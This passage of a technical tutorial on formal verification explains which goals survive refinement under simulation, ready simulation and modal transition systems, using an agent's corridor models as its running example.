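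## Which goals survive in which direction

If M refines a looser model N (M ≼ N), then any guarantee that holds for all behaviours of N also holds for all behaviours of M, and anything that some behaviour of M achieves, some behaviour of N achieves too. For example, C5 ≼ C3. C3 has no way to get from the left end to the right end in one move, so C5 has none either. C5 has a way to get there in four moves, so C3 has one too.

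### Matching a path step by step

Let R be a simulation that shows M ≼ N, and take any path s₀, s₁, s₂, … in M from an initial state. N has an initial state t₀ with (s₀, t₀) in R. The first step of the path goes from s₀ to s₁ under some action, so N has a step from t₀ under the same action to some t₁ with (s₁, t₁) in R. N can match each later step in the same way. Paired states have equal labels, so the resulting path in N has the same actions and readings as the path in M.

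If a goal depends only on the actions and readings along a path, each path of M meets it exactly when the matching path in N does. So if every path of N meets the goal, every path of M does too. If some path of M meets the goal, so does the matching path in N.

If success is possible from a state of M, it is also possible from that state's partners in N, but not necessarily from N's other states. So even if M can succeed from each of its initial states, N may have initial states that are not partners of these and from which success is impossible.

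Goals may not carry over when a model can stop. In the motor example, ab simulates ab + a. Every complete run of ab (one that continues as long as it can) includes b, the move right, but ab + a has a complete run that ends when the motor fails. The matching path in ab is incomplete because b can still follow. RWTH Aachen states the result for complete runs only when M has no stopped states. Clarke, Grumberg and Long (1994), in *Model Checking and Abstraction*, avoid the problem by adding a loop to every stopped state. If we do this to the motor models and label the loops "wait", ab no longer simulates ab + a, because the agent can wait after a failure and t1 has no "wait" step. The corridor models don't have this problem because both moves are possible everywhere, so they never stop.

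### A logic of single steps

Van Glabbeek proves that, for models with only action labels and one initial state each, the simulation preorder M ≼ N holds if and only if N satisfies every formula of a small logic that M satisfies. The formulas of this logic use only "true", "and" and the operator ⟨a⟩ from the motor example.

One half of the proof repeats the matching argument. If s satisfies ⟨a⟩φ, it has an a-step to some s′ where φ is true. The partner t of s then has an a-step to a partner of s′, where φ is also true by induction on the length of the formula.

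For the other half, we pair s with t whenever t satisfies every formula that s satisfies, and show that this relation is a simulation. Suppose s has an a-step to s′, and suppose that every a-successor of t fails some formula that s′ satisfies. We choose one such formula for each successor and let φ be their conjunction. Then s satisfies ⟨a⟩φ, so t does too, and some a-successor of t satisfies φ. But φ includes a formula that this successor fails, which is a contradiction.

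The conjunction has one formula for each a-successor of t, so finite conjunctions are enough if N has finitely many successors for each state and action, but not in general. Suppose the first a-step of N can lead, for any number n, to a branch with exactly n more a-steps. Let M be the same model with one extra branch that does a forever. A formula with finite conjunctions can describe only a limited number of steps, and N has a branch at least that long, so N satisfies every such formula that M satisfies. But N does not simulate M, because the defender must choose a finite branch at the first step and eventually runs out of moves.

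Adding "or" to the logic changes nothing. *On the Unification of Process Semantics* (Romero-Hernández and de Frutos-Escrig, 2011) shows that we can always move "or" to the outside of a formula, which leaves a list of alternatives, each of which the original logic can express. But no logic that matches simulation can contain the negation of each of its formulas, as Katoen (2010) explains in *Abstraction*. Suppose one did, with truth passing from N to M whenever M ≼ N. If M satisfied φ and N did not, N would satisfy "not φ", and so would M, which is a contradiction. Truth would therefore also pass from M to N, so simulation in one direction would imply simulation in the other, but in general it does not.

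### Universal and existential formulas

CTL* is a standard logic for goals such as "eventually reach the door", which set no fixed limit on the number of steps. Its formulas describe states by their labels and use two quantifiers over the paths from a state. ∀ means "on every path" and ∃ means "on some path". Other operators describe a single path. Xφ means that φ is true after one step, Fφ that it is true at some point, Gφ that it is true at every point, and φ U ψ that ψ is true at some point and φ is true at every point before then. For example, ∀G¬bad means that no path ever enters a bad state.

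The universal fragment, ∀CTL*, contains only the path quantifier ∀, and the existential fragment, ∃CTL*, contains only ∃. Both allow "not" only directly in front of a state label, because elsewhere it could turn one quantifier into the other. For example, "not on every path" means "on some path not".

Grumberg and Long (1991), in *Model Checking and Modular Verification*, proved that if M ≼ N, every ∀CTL* formula that is true in N is also true in M. Clarke and colleagues used the same principle to check large systems, such as an arithmetic circuit with more than 10¹³⁰⁰ reachable states, through small abstract models. They mention that Bensalem and others studied which formulas carry over in a logic of fixed points in 1992.

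The result for ∃CTL* follows by negation. Suppose an initial state of M satisfies an existential formula but the state of N that simulates it does not. The negation of that formula is universal and true at the state in N, so it is also true at the state in M, which contradicts the assumption.

If a goal has a single ∀ at the front, it is enough that N has all of M's traces. The theorem also covers formulas with one ∀ inside another, and for these it matters that N simulates M. An example is the earlier agent that can only move right and does not know whether the corridor has four cells or five. In one model the first move settles the length, and in the other the length stays open until the third move. The goal ∀X(∀XX right end ∨ ∀XX ¬right end) requires that, after the first move, it is already fixed whether two more moves will bring the agent to the right end. The model that settles the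 length early meets this goal and the other does not, although they have the same traces.

The theorem also has a converse for finite models in which every state has a successor. RWTH Aachen's slides show that if every ∀CTL* formula true in N is true in M, then M ≼ N. So for these models, no relation weaker than simulation preserves every universal goal.

Grumberg and Long also show how to turn a universal goal into a model. For each formula in ∀CTL, a slightly smaller logic, they construct a model T that allows everything the formula allows, so that M satisfies the formula exactly when M ≼ T. For the goal of never standing at the right end, T could have two states, "left end" and "middle", with steps under both actions from each state to itself and to the other. Since ≼ is a preorder, preservation is then immediate: if M ≼ N and N ≼ T, then M ≼ T. (A goal with "eventually" also needs a condition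 that stops T from putting success off forever.)

The preservation results were originally meant for checking a large system one part at a time. In that setting, a component running alongside others can do nothing that it could not do alone, so the component by itself simulates the whole system. A universal goal proved for the component is therefore true in every system that contains it. An existential goal may fail in the larger system, because another component may block the behaviour that achieved it.

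All these results assume that M and N describe the goal in the same terms. When the old model is the looser one, Clarke and colleagues' rule translates the terms by replacing each abstract value with the list of concrete values that map to it. For example, "middle" in C3 becomes "cell 2, cell 3 or cell 4" in C5. No such rule exists for the other direction, because C3 has no term that means "cell 3".

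### Sorting goals by direction

Technion's *Model Checking, Abstractions and Reductions* (2022) sorts goals by quantifier and by whether they require something to hold at all times or to happen eventually. The table below adds the direction in which each kind survives. "Yes" means that simulation alone guarantees the result. "No" means that the goal may or may not survive.

| Goal | Formula | Kept if the new model refines the old? | Kept if the old model refines the new? |
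|---|---|---|---|
| Never enter a bad state | ∀G¬bad | yes | no |
| Always succeed eventually | ∀F success | yes | no |
| Success is possible | ∃F success | no | yes |
| Staying out of bad states forever is possible | ∃G¬bad | no | yes |
| Success always remains possible | ∀G∃F success | no | no |

A refinement can lose possibilities because it has less behaviour. Suppose the middle of the corridor is a single sticky cell, so that an agent there stays put whichever way it tries to move. C3 simulates this corridor, since each move from "middle" in C3 can also leave the agent in "middle". But the sticky corridor has no path from the left end to the right end, although C3 does.

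The last goal in the table puts a possibility inside a guarantee. Grumberg and Long give it as an example of a formula that ∀CTL* cannot express. Suppose C3+ is C3 with one more state, "stuck", which gives the reading "middle". Both moves from "stuck" lead back to it, and a move right from the left end may lead to it. C3+ simulates C3 because it contains all of C3. C3 also simulates C3+, with "middle" as the partner of both "middle" and "stuck". The right end always remains reachable in C3, but in C3+ the agent may get stuck for good. So even simulation in both directions does not preserve this goal.

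Bisimulation preserves goals that mix universal and existential path quantifiers. According to RWTH Aachen's slides, bisimilar states satisfy the same CTL* formulas, which include these mixed ones. An agent's goals often have this form, such as "never do anything irreversible" and "always leave a way to shut the machine down".

The table omits goals about what an agent can force when it does not control every choice, which need alternating simulation. It also omits goals about secrecy or probability, which are not claims about single behaviours.

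### Utilities as bounds

A utility can be treated in the same way if its value for a path depends only on the actions and readings along that path. Examples are the number of moves before the right end, or a sum of rewards attached to the readings. If M ≼ N, each path of M has a matching path in N with the same value. The values that occur in M therefore all occur in N, and so

worst(N) ≤ worst(M) ≤ best(M) ≤ best(N),

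where "worst" and "best" are the lower and upper limits of the values over all paths. The looser model gives an interval, and the values in every refinement lie inside it.

Matching paths have the same actions, so these bounds also apply separately to each plan that M can carry out. If the plan is to always move right from the left end, reaching the right end takes exactly 3 moves in C4 and exactly 4 in C5. In C3 the number ranges from 2 to infinity. This range contains both exact values, but it gives no useful upper limit, and neither C4 nor C5 attains its lower limit.

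How much this helps depends on how the agent chooses. Suppose every model also has a trolley that takes exactly six moves to get from the left end to the right end. An agent that uses C3 and plans for the worst case will take the trolley, since walking might never get it to the right end. If the corridor is C5, the trolley still arrives in six moves, but walking would have taken four. An agent that plans for the best case will walk and expect to arrive in two moves, which is impossible in C5. Worst-case values therefore remain guarantees after refinement, but the plan that looked best in the looser model may not be best in the refined one.

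The bounds require paired states to have equal utility. If an agent that drops from C5 to C3 had given its three inner cells the utilities 1, 10 and 2, no single number is right for "middle". The agent can still keep the bounds by storing both 1 and 10 and using 1 for worst cases and 10 for best cases, but the interval between the bounds becomes wider. This works for any path utility that never falls when the utility of a state on the path rises, such as a sum.

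### Why "eventually" fails in C3 and how fairness repairs it

Suppose again that the agent starts at the left end and always moves right. The goal "eventually at the right end" is true in C4 and C5, where the agent always reaches the right end, but false in C3, where it can stay in the middle forever. This is consistent with the preservation theorem, under which universal goals true in C3 are also true in its refinements, but those true in the refinements need not be true in C3.

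The endless path exists because C3 stands for corridors of every length. If an agent reads "middle" a hundred times in a row, it could be in a corridor with a hundred inner cells. Every finite part of the endless path is therefore possible in some corridor, but the whole path would need a corridor with no right end.

A fairness assumption excludes such paths. Grumberg and Long attach pairs of state sets (P, Q) to a model. They call a path fair if, for every pair whose P it visits infinitely often, it also visits Q infinitely often. The quantifiers ∀ and ∃ then apply only to fair paths. For C3, let P contain "middle" and Q contain "right end". A path that stays in the middle forever visits P infinitely often and never visits Q, so it is unfair. Every fair path reaches the right end, so C3 now meets the goal. There is still no limit on the number of moves, because a fair path can stay in the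 middle for any finite time.

To carry the goal over to a refinement, we now need a stronger check than plain simulation. Grumberg and Long require N to match every fair path of M with a fair path. C5 passes, even though it has no fairness pairs of its own, because the agent reads "middle" three times and then "right end" forever, and the matching path in C3 is fair. The corridor with the sticky cell fails. C3 simulates it in the plain sense, but can match the agent's path there only by staying in the middle forever, which is unfair. It should fail, since an agent in the sticky corridor never reaches the right end.

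To make this assumption, someone has to justify that the corridor has an end and that the agent can get through it. Whether the assumption holds also depends on how the agent moves. If the agent may turn back, C5 has a path on which it paces between cells 2 and 3 forever. The matching path in C3 is unfair, so the assumption removes from C3 a behaviour that the real corridor allows. A designer who kept the assumption could then prove in C3 that the agent always leaves the middle eventually, however it moves, which is false in C5.

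### False alarms

A universal goal that fails in the looser model may still hold in the refinement. Katoen calls this weak preservation, because only positive results carry over. Suppose the floor at the right end is wet for the first two moves, and the goal is to stay off it until it dries. C3 has a path from the left end to the middle and then to the right end, which breaks the goal. In C5 the agent can't reach the right end before the fourth move, so the goal holds.

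Existential goals have the opposite problem. The same path in C3 makes it look possible to reach the right end in two moves when it is not. The usual construction includes an abstract step if any of the merged states has it. In *Three-Valued Abstractions of Games*, De Alfaro, Godefroid and Jagadeesan point out that this suits only universal properties, and that verifying existential ones also requires steps that every merged state can take. Modal transition systems provide these steps.

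If the detailed model is available, we can test an alarm by replaying its path there. After one move right from the left end of C5, the agent is in cell 2. The path in C3 next goes from "middle" to "right end", a step that is possible only from cell 4. We can separate cells 2 and 4 by splitting "middle" into one state for cells 2 and 3 and another for cell 4, both with the reading "middle". In the new model, the agent needs at least three moves to reach the right end, so the alarm about the wet floor disappears.

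The alarm about staying in the middle forever remains, because a move right from the merged state for cells 2 and 3 may lead back to it. Splitting this state too removes the alarm, but the result is C5 itself. So whether a small model is enough depends on the goal.

*Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*, by Clarke, Grumberg, Jha, Lu and Veith, automates this loop of checking, replaying and splitting. They tried it on a Fujitsu hardware design with about 500 latches and 10,000 lines of code. Abstractions that preserve every CTL* formula in both directions cause no false alarms, but Clarke, Grumberg and Long found in earlier work that they usually simplify a model very little.

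An agent that has replaced C5 with C3 and kept no copy of C5 can't replay an alarm to check it. It must either treat every alarm as real, which may lead it to give up plans that would have worked, or test the alarm in the corridor itself. Testing for a wet floor carries little risk, but if the alarm is about something that can't be undone, a test could cause the outcome the goal was meant to prevent.

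## Ready simulation: keeping track of what a model cannot do

As we saw, a model with all its steps removed still refines the original, so a refinement in the plain sense can lose any of the original's abilities. It can also lose just one ability, which is harder to spot.

Let D5 be C5 without the move right from cell 3. An agent that starts at the left end of D5 can get no further than cell 3, so it never reaches the right end. C3 still simulates D5, because the pairs (s, f(s)) that worked for C5 also work for D5, which has one fewer step to match. C5 simulates D5 for the same reason, even though the plan "move right four times" succeeds from the left end of C5 and fails after two moves in D5.

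### Comparing menus

Call the set of actions possible in a state its menu. Two stronger relations add a condition on the menus of paired states:

- In a complete simulation, paired states agree on whether they are stuck. If one has an empty menu, so does the other.
- In a ready simulation, paired states have the same menu.

*Unifying the Linear Time-Branching Time Spectrum of Strong Process Semantics* (de Frutos Escrig, Gregorio Rodríguez and colleagues, 2013) uses "constrained simulations" of this kind to sort the known equivalences between models into layers.

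Complete simulation, the earlier fix that detected the failing motor but not the locking door, does not detect the damage in D5 either. The agent can move left from every cell of D5, so D5 has no stuck states. C3 has none either, so the pairs (s, f(s)) form a complete simulation.

Ready simulation detects the missing move in cell 3 of D5, whose menu contains only "left", whereas "middle" in C3 has both moves. No other state of C3 gives the reading "middle", so cell 3 has no partner. Ready simulation also detects the door that may lock behind the agent, because the state behind the locked door offers only the move right, while its partner also offers the way out.

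To check for a ready simulation, we can run the earlier deletion procedure starting with only the pairs that have equal menus as well as equal labels. For D5 against C3, there are four such pairs, and none includes D5's cell 3. The first round deletes the pairs for cells 2 and 4, because the agent can move from them to cell 3, which has no partner. The second round deletes the pairs for the two ends. This leaves every cell of D5 without a partner, including the right end, where the agent has already met its goal. For C4 and C5 against C3, the extra condition changes nothing because both moves are possible in every cell.

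The literature defines ready simulation in several ways. *Bisimulation Can't Be Traced* (Bloom, Istrail and Meyer, 1995) requires that if s cannot do a, then its partner t cannot either. Since t already has to match whatever s can do, the two states can do exactly the same actions. *Bisimulation Through Probabilistic Testing (Preliminary Report)* (Larsen and Skou, 1989) introduced the same relation under the name "2/3-bisimulation". In this version, if t has a step under a, then s must have one too, but the states reached by these two steps need not be partners, as they would in a bisimulation.

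### Noticing a refusal

Van Glabbeek describes a machine that lets an observer find out which actions are on a state's menu. It has one button for each action. If the action is possible, the button goes down and a green light stays on until the action is finished. If it is impossible, the button does not move, and the observer can record a refusal. An undo button returns the machine to its previous state, so the observer can try several continuations from the same point.

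Without the green light, the observer could never be sure that the machine had refused an action, because a button that stays up might mean only that the last action is still running. The observer would then learn no more than plain simulation compares. Lamps that display the whole menu would add no information if there are finitely many actions, because the observer can try every button. Someone who compares two models on a computer can return to any state, although a real corridor has no undo button.

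The model's designer decides whether a blocked move counts as a refusal. In the corridor models, a move against an end wall is possible and changes nothing. Suppose the designer models the damage in the same way, so that a move right from cell 3 leaves the agent in cell 3. Every cell then allows both moves, and C3 can match the failed move with its step from "middle" to "middle". The ready simulation succeeds even though the right end is unreachable from the left, as in D5, because ready simulation detects the loss of an action but not the loss of an outcome.

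### Which goals become safe

Plain simulation preserves formulas built only from "true", "and" and ⟨a⟩. Ready simulation also preserves the formula "a is impossible here", or ¬⟨a⟩true. Bloom and colleagues call the formulas of this logic denial formulas. They show that, if every state has finitely many successors, N ready-simulates M exactly when N satisfies every denial formula that M satisfies. The proof follows the one for plain simulation, with the added step that if a is impossible in s, it is also impossible in the partner of s.

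The left end of D5 satisfies ⟨right⟩⟨right⟩¬⟨right⟩true, which means the agent can move right twice and reach a state where it cannot move right again. No state of C3 satisfies it, so the formula is a short explanation of why the check failed.

The logic allows "not" only in front of a single possible action, so it still lacks the negations of many of its own formulas. As a result, a formula true in M is guaranteed to be true in N, but the reverse still doesn't hold in general. The negations of these formulas carry over from N to M. For example, if M can reach a state where a is impossible, so can N, which means that if every reachable state of N allows a, every reachable state of M does too.

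If we add each state's menu to its label, ready simulation becomes plain simulation between the relabelled models. The earlier theorem about universal goals then applies unchanged, and those goals can now mention which actions are possible. The table shows what this means for a new model that refines the old one.

| Goal proved in the old model | Plain simulation | Complete simulation | Ready simulation |
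|---|---|---|---|
| Never enter a bad state | kept | kept | kept |
| Never get stuck | may fail | kept | kept |
| Succeed on every complete run | may fail if the new model can stop | kept | kept |
| A given action is always possible | may fail | may fail | kept |
| A plan that is sure to work stays sure to work | may fail | may fail | kept |
| Success is possible | may fail | may fail | may fail |

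The entry about plans is the most useful for an agent. Suppose a plan is sure to work from a state t of N, meaning that whatever happens, each action is possible when its turn comes and the last one always leads to success. Let s be a state of M whose partner is t. The first action is possible in s because s and t have the same menu. Any state it leads to has a partner among the states that the same action reaches from t, so the second action is possible there too, and so on to the end of the plan. The final state has the same label as its partner, so the plan succeeds in M.

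Preserving a goal such as "always leave a way to shut the machine down" generally requires bisimulation. But ready simulation is enough if the old model has a single "off" action that is always possible and always leads to a state labelled "off".

Ready simulation is not enough when success depends on which of several outcomes an action has. In C3, moving right from "middle" may lead to the right end. The earlier corridor with a single sticky cell has the same available moves as C3, but the agent never leaves the middle. C3 still ready-simulates that corridor. Requiring ready simulation in both directions doesn't help, because C3 and the earlier C3+ allow both moves in every state and so ready-simulate each other.

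### Is the remaining difference real?

Two models are ready similar if each ready-simulates the other. Bloom and colleagues use the trees a(bc+bd) and a(bc+bd) + abc to show that ready similar models need not be bisimilar. In the corridor, let a, b and c again stand for entering, moving right and going back out, and let d stand for taking a lift. In both trees, the agent can enter and move right, and then finds either the way out or the lift open. The larger tree has an extra branch in which, once the agent has entered, it can only find the way out open after moving right.

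The larger tree contains the smaller one and has the same initial menu, so it ready-simulates it. For the other direction, we need partners for the states on the extra branch:

- After a, the menu on the extra branch is {b}. The state after a in the smaller tree also has the menu {b}, so it can be the partner.
- After b, the menu on the extra branch is {c}. The smaller tree can choose the b step that leads to the menu {c}.
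- After c, both models have stopped.

The trees are not bisimilar because the attacker can take the extra branch, switch sides, and take the b step that leads to the lift. The defender can then only move to a state where c is possible and d is not. The formula ⟨a⟩¬⟨b⟩¬⟨c⟩true from earlier is true only of the larger tree.

Bloom and colleagues asked whether anyone could detect this difference by building the trees into larger programs and recording the complete traces. They considered all languages defined by GSOS rules, in which the next step of a compound program depends on what its parts can and cannot do next. They proved that, in any of these languages, putting either tree into the same context produces the same complete traces. They concluded that bisimulation makes too many distinctions, and that it is better used as a tool for proving programs correct than as the definition of correctness.

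Their broad class of languages includes operators that copy a running program and operators that act only when some action is impossible. It excludes the rules of Groote and Vaandrager that look several steps ahead, which do separate the trees and lead to 2-nested simulation instead.

A more practical example in the same paper is a communication link that accepts a message, waits one time unit, and then either delivers the message or reports that it was lost. In one version the link can lose the message only during the wait, and in the other it can also lose it on receipt. The two versions are ready similar but not bisimilar. Treating them as different would be odd for most purposes, since the user learns of the loss at the same moment in both.

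The difference between the two trees matters more if the agent's goal is to reach the lift. In a(bc+bd), an agent that has just entered always has a chance of finding the lift open. In the larger tree, it may have lost that chance without any sign. An observer who sees the way out open twenty times in a row can't exclude either tree, because neither specifies how often each branch occurs.

Larsen and Skou answered this by giving every step a probability. An observer who makes enough copies of the agent's situation just after it enters will then almost certainly see the lift open in at least one copy, if the lift can be open at all. Van Glabbeek considers such testing unrealistic, and adds that the observer could also measure the probabilities and so would distinguish more than bisimulation does. His objection concerns what an outsider can test, but a designer has both models and can check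 for bisimulation directly. This is worth doing if the goal mentions a possibility that must remain available.

### A second route to the same relation

Lüttgen and Vogler reached ready simulation from a weaker relation, failures inclusion. A failure of a model is a trace together with a set of actions that the model may refuse after it, and failures inclusion requires every failure of M to be a failure of N. For example, ab + ac and ab + ac + a(b+c) have the same failures. After a, the extra branch of the larger model can refuse neither b nor c, so it adds no new failures. But it leads to a state that offers both b and c, and no state of ab + ac does, so ready simulation distinguishes the two models.

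In *Ready Simulation for Concurrency* (2007), Lüttgen and Vogler add an "and" operator, which combines two models into one that has to meet both descriptions. A combined state is inconsistent if its two parts have different menus, or if some action on its menu leads only to inconsistent states.

Suppose we combine each of the two models above with a(b+c), which requires both b and c to be possible after entering. In ab + ac, every way of entering leads to a state where only one of them is possible, so the combination is inconsistent. The larger model's extra branch meets the requirement, so its combination is consistent, a difference that failures inclusion can't capture.

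Lüttgen and Vogler require that a consistent model never refine an inconsistent one. They also require that if one model refines another, it still does so after each is combined with the same third model, either by "and" or by running them in parallel. They prove that ready simulation is the most permissive relation that meets these conditions, and that a model refines "P and Q" exactly when it refines both P and Q. Someone who writes several requirements as models can therefore check a new model against each one separately.

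Their definition also allows for internal steps, which Bloom and colleagues leave out, and compares menus only in states where no internal step is possible. The corridor with a warm-up step before each move therefore passes against C4 in both directions, even though the warm-up is the only step possible while the motor is cold.

### The price of equal menus

Under plain simulation, a new model can't add actions if it refines the old one, and can't remove them if the old one refines it. Ready simulation forbids both changes in either case.

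Suppose the agent discovers a hatch in cell 3 of C5 and adds the action "climb" to its model. The new model simulates C5 in the plain sense, so the agent can still achieve anything it could achieve in C5. But the two models now allow different actions in cell 3, so neither ready-simulates the other. Removing an action also prevents ready simulation in both directions, even if the action could only have done harm. We could delete "climb" from the new model before running the check, but the guarantees would then hold only as long as the agent does not use the hatch.

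If the looser model N is deterministic, any ready simulation between a refinement and N is a bisimulation. The earlier argument for deterministic models in which every action is always possible also works when related states have equal menus. So an agent whose old model is C5 can adopt a ready refinement only if it is bisimilar to C5. A ready refinement of C3 can differ from C3, but only in where a move leads.

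A looser model can also leave open whether an action is possible, but it needs a separate state for each set of available actions. If we give C3 a second "middle" state where the only available move is to the left, and connect it to the other states in the obvious way, the enlarged model ready-simulates both C5 and D5. If ten actions may or may not be available in the middle, this kind of model could need up to 1,024 middle states, while a model that marks each step as required or permitted needs only one.

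## Modal transition systems: required and merely permitted steps

Ready simulation fixes the full set of actions available in each state, so a designer who needs to protect one action has to fix all the others too. A modal transition system lets the designer decide separately for each step whether it is required or optional. Every refinement has to keep the required steps, called must steps, but can drop the optional ones. The model permits both kinds, so both count as may steps, and it forbids any step it does not contain.

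Kim Larsen and Bent Thomsen proposed modal transition systems in 1988. Antonik, Huth and colleagues explain in *Complexity of Decision Problems for Mixed and Modal Specifications* that bisimulation often leaves designers too little freedom, while simulation "only limits faulty behaviours, without enforcing any correct ones". Modal transition systems grew out of work on systems whose parts are built by separate teams. Bauer, Juhl and colleagues write in *Extending Modal Transition Systems with Structured Labels* that each team had to prove its component interchangeable with its description in every setting, although the component would only ever run in one.

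Optional steps also allow one system to satisfy two different partial descriptions. *20 Years of Modal and Mixed Specifications* (Antonik, Huth and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a measuring device. One description covers requests, sensor readings and reports, and another requires the device to log every reading. If both are ordinary transition systems, no device is bisimilar to both, because the first has no "log" action. If the first makes logging optional and the second makes requests and reports optional, a single device can satisfy both.

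### Modal refinement

Let M and N be modal transition systems. M modally refines N if there is a relation R that pairs each initial state of M with an initial state of N, and every pair (s, t) in R meets these conditions:

1. s and t have the same state label.
2. For every may step in M from s to some s′, N has a may step from t to some t′ under the same action, with (s′, t′) in R.
3. For every must step in N from t to some t′, M has a must step from s to some s′ under the same action, with (s′, t′) in R.

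Condition 2 prevents M from adding behaviour that N forbids, and condition 3 prevents M from losing behaviour that N requires.

If N has no must steps, condition 3 holds trivially, and R only has to be a simulation of M's may steps by N's. If all the steps of both models are must steps, conditions 2 and 3 together require each model to match the other's steps, so R is a bisimulation. Researchers call a model with only must steps an implementation. It is an ordinary transition system, and all its refinements are bisimilar to it.

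The deletion procedure for simulation works here too, except that it also deletes pairs that violate condition 3. Beneš, Křetínský and colleagues (2009) confirm that this check takes polynomial time in *Checking Thorough Refinement on Modal Transition Systems Is EXPTIME-Complete*.

### The corridor with required steps

To write C3 as a modal system, we must decide which of its steps are required. A safe rule is to require a step only if every cell that the state stands for has it. All the steps from the two ends are then required. At the left end, for example, an agent that moves right always arrives in the middle, and one that moves left always stays where it is. None of the steps from the middle can be required, because a move right leads to the right end from cell 4 of C5 but to another middle cell from cell 2. C4 and C5 are both implementations of the resulting system, which we call modal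 C3.

Unfortunately, so is D5, the damaged corridor with no move right from cell 3. D5 keeps every move from its two ends, and modal C3 requires no moves from the middle. Even a corridor with no moves from its inner cells would qualify.

We need to require that a move right from "middle" leads to at least one of "middle" and "right end". Turning just one of these optional steps into a required one doesn't help, because cell 4 of C5 would have no partner if we required the step to "middle", and cells 2 and 3 would have none if we required the step to "right end".

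A disjunctive modal transition system can express this. Fahrenberg and Legay (2016), in *A Linear-Time—Branching-Time Spectrum for Behavioral Specification Theories*, define its requirements as sets of options. Each option consists of an action and a target state, and an implementation must have at least one option from each set. Every option must also be a may step. Condition 3 becomes:

3′. For every requirement B of t, s has a requirement A such that, for each option (a, s′) in A, B contains an option (a, t′) with (s′, t′) in R.

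An ordinary must step is a requirement with one option. So if M is an implementation, condition 3′ requires s to have a step that matches some option in B.

For the disjunctive C3, we keep the musts at the two ends and add two requirements to "middle":

- right to "middle", or right to "right end"
- left to "middle", or left to "left end"

Every inner cell of C4 and C5 has one outcome for each move, and that outcome is among the options, so both corridors pass. Cell 3 of D5 has no move to the right, so it cannot be paired with "middle". The other cells then lose their partners as they did under ready simulation, which excludes D5.

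The requirement still admits two models that a designer might not expect. One is C3, read as an implementation in which the floor is slippery and either outcome can happen. Antonik and colleagues describe a variant by Schmidt and Fecher that would exclude this model by requiring exactly one option from each set. The other is the corridor with the single sticky cell, which ready simulation also accepts. The requirement admits it because a move right from that cell leads back to "middle", which is one of the options.

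Unlike ready simulation, this approach can leave open whether an action exists. If we add an optional step "climb" from "middle" to a new state "loft", the result is refined both by C5 and by a version of C5 with a hatch into a loft. This flexibility takes little extra computation, since Beneš, Černá and Křetínský (2011) show in *Modal transition systems* that refinement is no harder to check for disjunctive systems than for ordinary modal ones.

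A related approach marks actions instead of steps. In a covariant-contravariant simulation, the old model must match the new one on some actions, the new must match the old on others, and each must match the other on a third group. Aceto, Fábregas and colleagues give translations in both directions between this relation and modal refinement. The translations preserve the order between models and the properties that the corresponding logics can express, so the choice between the two approaches is largely a matter of convenience.

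### Guaranteed, ruled out or not yet settled

In an ordinary transition system, a formula is either true or false. Huth (2005) points out in *Refinement is complete for implementations* that a loose model and its refinement must therefore be bisimilar if every formula built from ⟨a⟩, "and" and "not" is to keep its truth value in the refinement. A looser model needs a third truth value.

Modal models provide it by evaluating each formula twice, once pessimistically and once optimistically:

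- The model guarantees ⟨a⟩φ if some must step under a leads to a state where it guarantees φ.
- The model allows ⟨a⟩φ if some may step under a leads to a state where it allows φ.
- The model guarantees "not φ" if it does not allow φ, and allows "not φ" if it does not guarantee φ.

To guarantee an "and" formula, a model must guarantee both parts, and to allow one, it must allow both parts. A model rules out any formula it does not allow. A formula that it allows but does not guarantee is not yet settled.

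Here are three goals for an agent at the left end of modal C3:

| Goal | Verdict in modal C3 | In its implementations |
|---|---|---|
| One move right can reach the middle | guaranteed | true in all |
| One move right can reach the right end | ruled out | false in all |
| Two moves right can reach the right end | not yet settled | true with three cells, false in C4 and C5 |

Disjunctive requirements settle more goals, because a model also guarantees ⟨a⟩φ if every option in one of its requirements is an a-step to a state where it guarantees φ. So the disjunctive C3 guarantees that the agent can move right from the middle, which the modal C3 leaves unsettled.

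Refinement keeps both firm verdicts, so only unsettled goals can change their verdict when an agent refines its model. Must steps carry over from the looser model to the refinement, and every may step in the refinement has a match in the looser model, so the induction used for plain simulation works in both directions at once. Huth credits Larsen with the result that, if every state has finitely many successors, M refines N exactly when M guarantees every formula of this logic that N guarantees.

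This also limits what an agent can lose by moving to a coarser model. If the old model refines the new one, the new model may no longer guarantee a goal that the old one guaranteed, but it cannot rule that goal out, because the old model would then have ruled it out too.

Modal refinement also preserves goals that mix ∀ and ∃, as Antonik and colleagues report. Here ∀ means all paths of may steps, and ∃ means some path of must steps. This includes goals such as "success always remains possible", which plain simulation does not preserve in either direction.

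A designer can express the goal of always being able to shut a machine down with a two-state model, whose states are "on" and "off". Every action may lead from either state to either state, and the only must step is the action "shut down" from "on" to "off". A new model that uses these labels and actions refines this one exactly when "shut down" can lead to "off" from each of its reachable "on" states. The new model can otherwise gain or lose actions freely, which ready simulation would not allow. The designer has to list the actions in advance, because a modal model forbids any action it does not include.

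For the corridor, the goal that the right end always remains reachable is unsettled in modal C3, since it is true in C5 and false in D5. It is also unsettled in the disjunctive C3, because of the sticky corridor.

Goals with "eventually" also require ruling out deadlocks. Suppose the agent can only move right, and a model of C4 makes all these moves optional. Every endless path in the model reaches the right end, but an implementation can drop the move from cell 2 and leave the agent stuck there. Antonik and colleagues note that an implementation need not keep any of the optional steps in a fork. Deadlocks cannot occur if every reachable state of the looser model has at least one must step or disjunctive requirement, and the earlier path-matching argument then applies. The disjunctive C3 meets this condition, but the modal C3 does not.

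### Unsettled goals that every implementation settles

A goal may be "not yet settled" even though it has the same truth value in every implementation. Huth's example is the formula "a is possible or a is impossible" in a state where a is optional. The formula is true in every implementation, but the evaluation does not guarantee it because the model guarantees neither half.

The optimistic evaluation can be wrong in the same way. Antonik and colleagues describe a program with two integers, x and y, in which y can be odd only at a moment when x is even. The goal is that y is odd at some point and that x is odd whenever y is. An implementation can satisfy the first half by making y odd at that moment, or the second by making y even, so the optimistic evaluation allows the conjunction even though no implementation satisfies both halves.

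An exact verdict requires considering all implementations. For CTL, a widely used part of CTL*, the time this takes can grow exponentially with the length of the formula, whereas the two evaluations together take about as long as two ordinary checks. Antonik and colleagues examined a public collection of common property patterns and found that the pessimistic evaluation is exact for many of them and becomes exact for the others after a slight rewriting. But they also cite a CTL formula for which no rewriting works, even in CTL*.

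So a designer can rely on "guaranteed" and "ruled out", but "not yet settled" may mean only that the evaluation was too coarse. In *The Modal Logic of Abstraction Refinement*, Piribauer and Zschuppe (2026) study how refining an abstraction can change verdicts. They add two operators to CTL, meaning "in some refinement" and "in all refinements", and give upper and lower bounds on the logical laws these operators obey.

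### Refinement compared with containment of implementations

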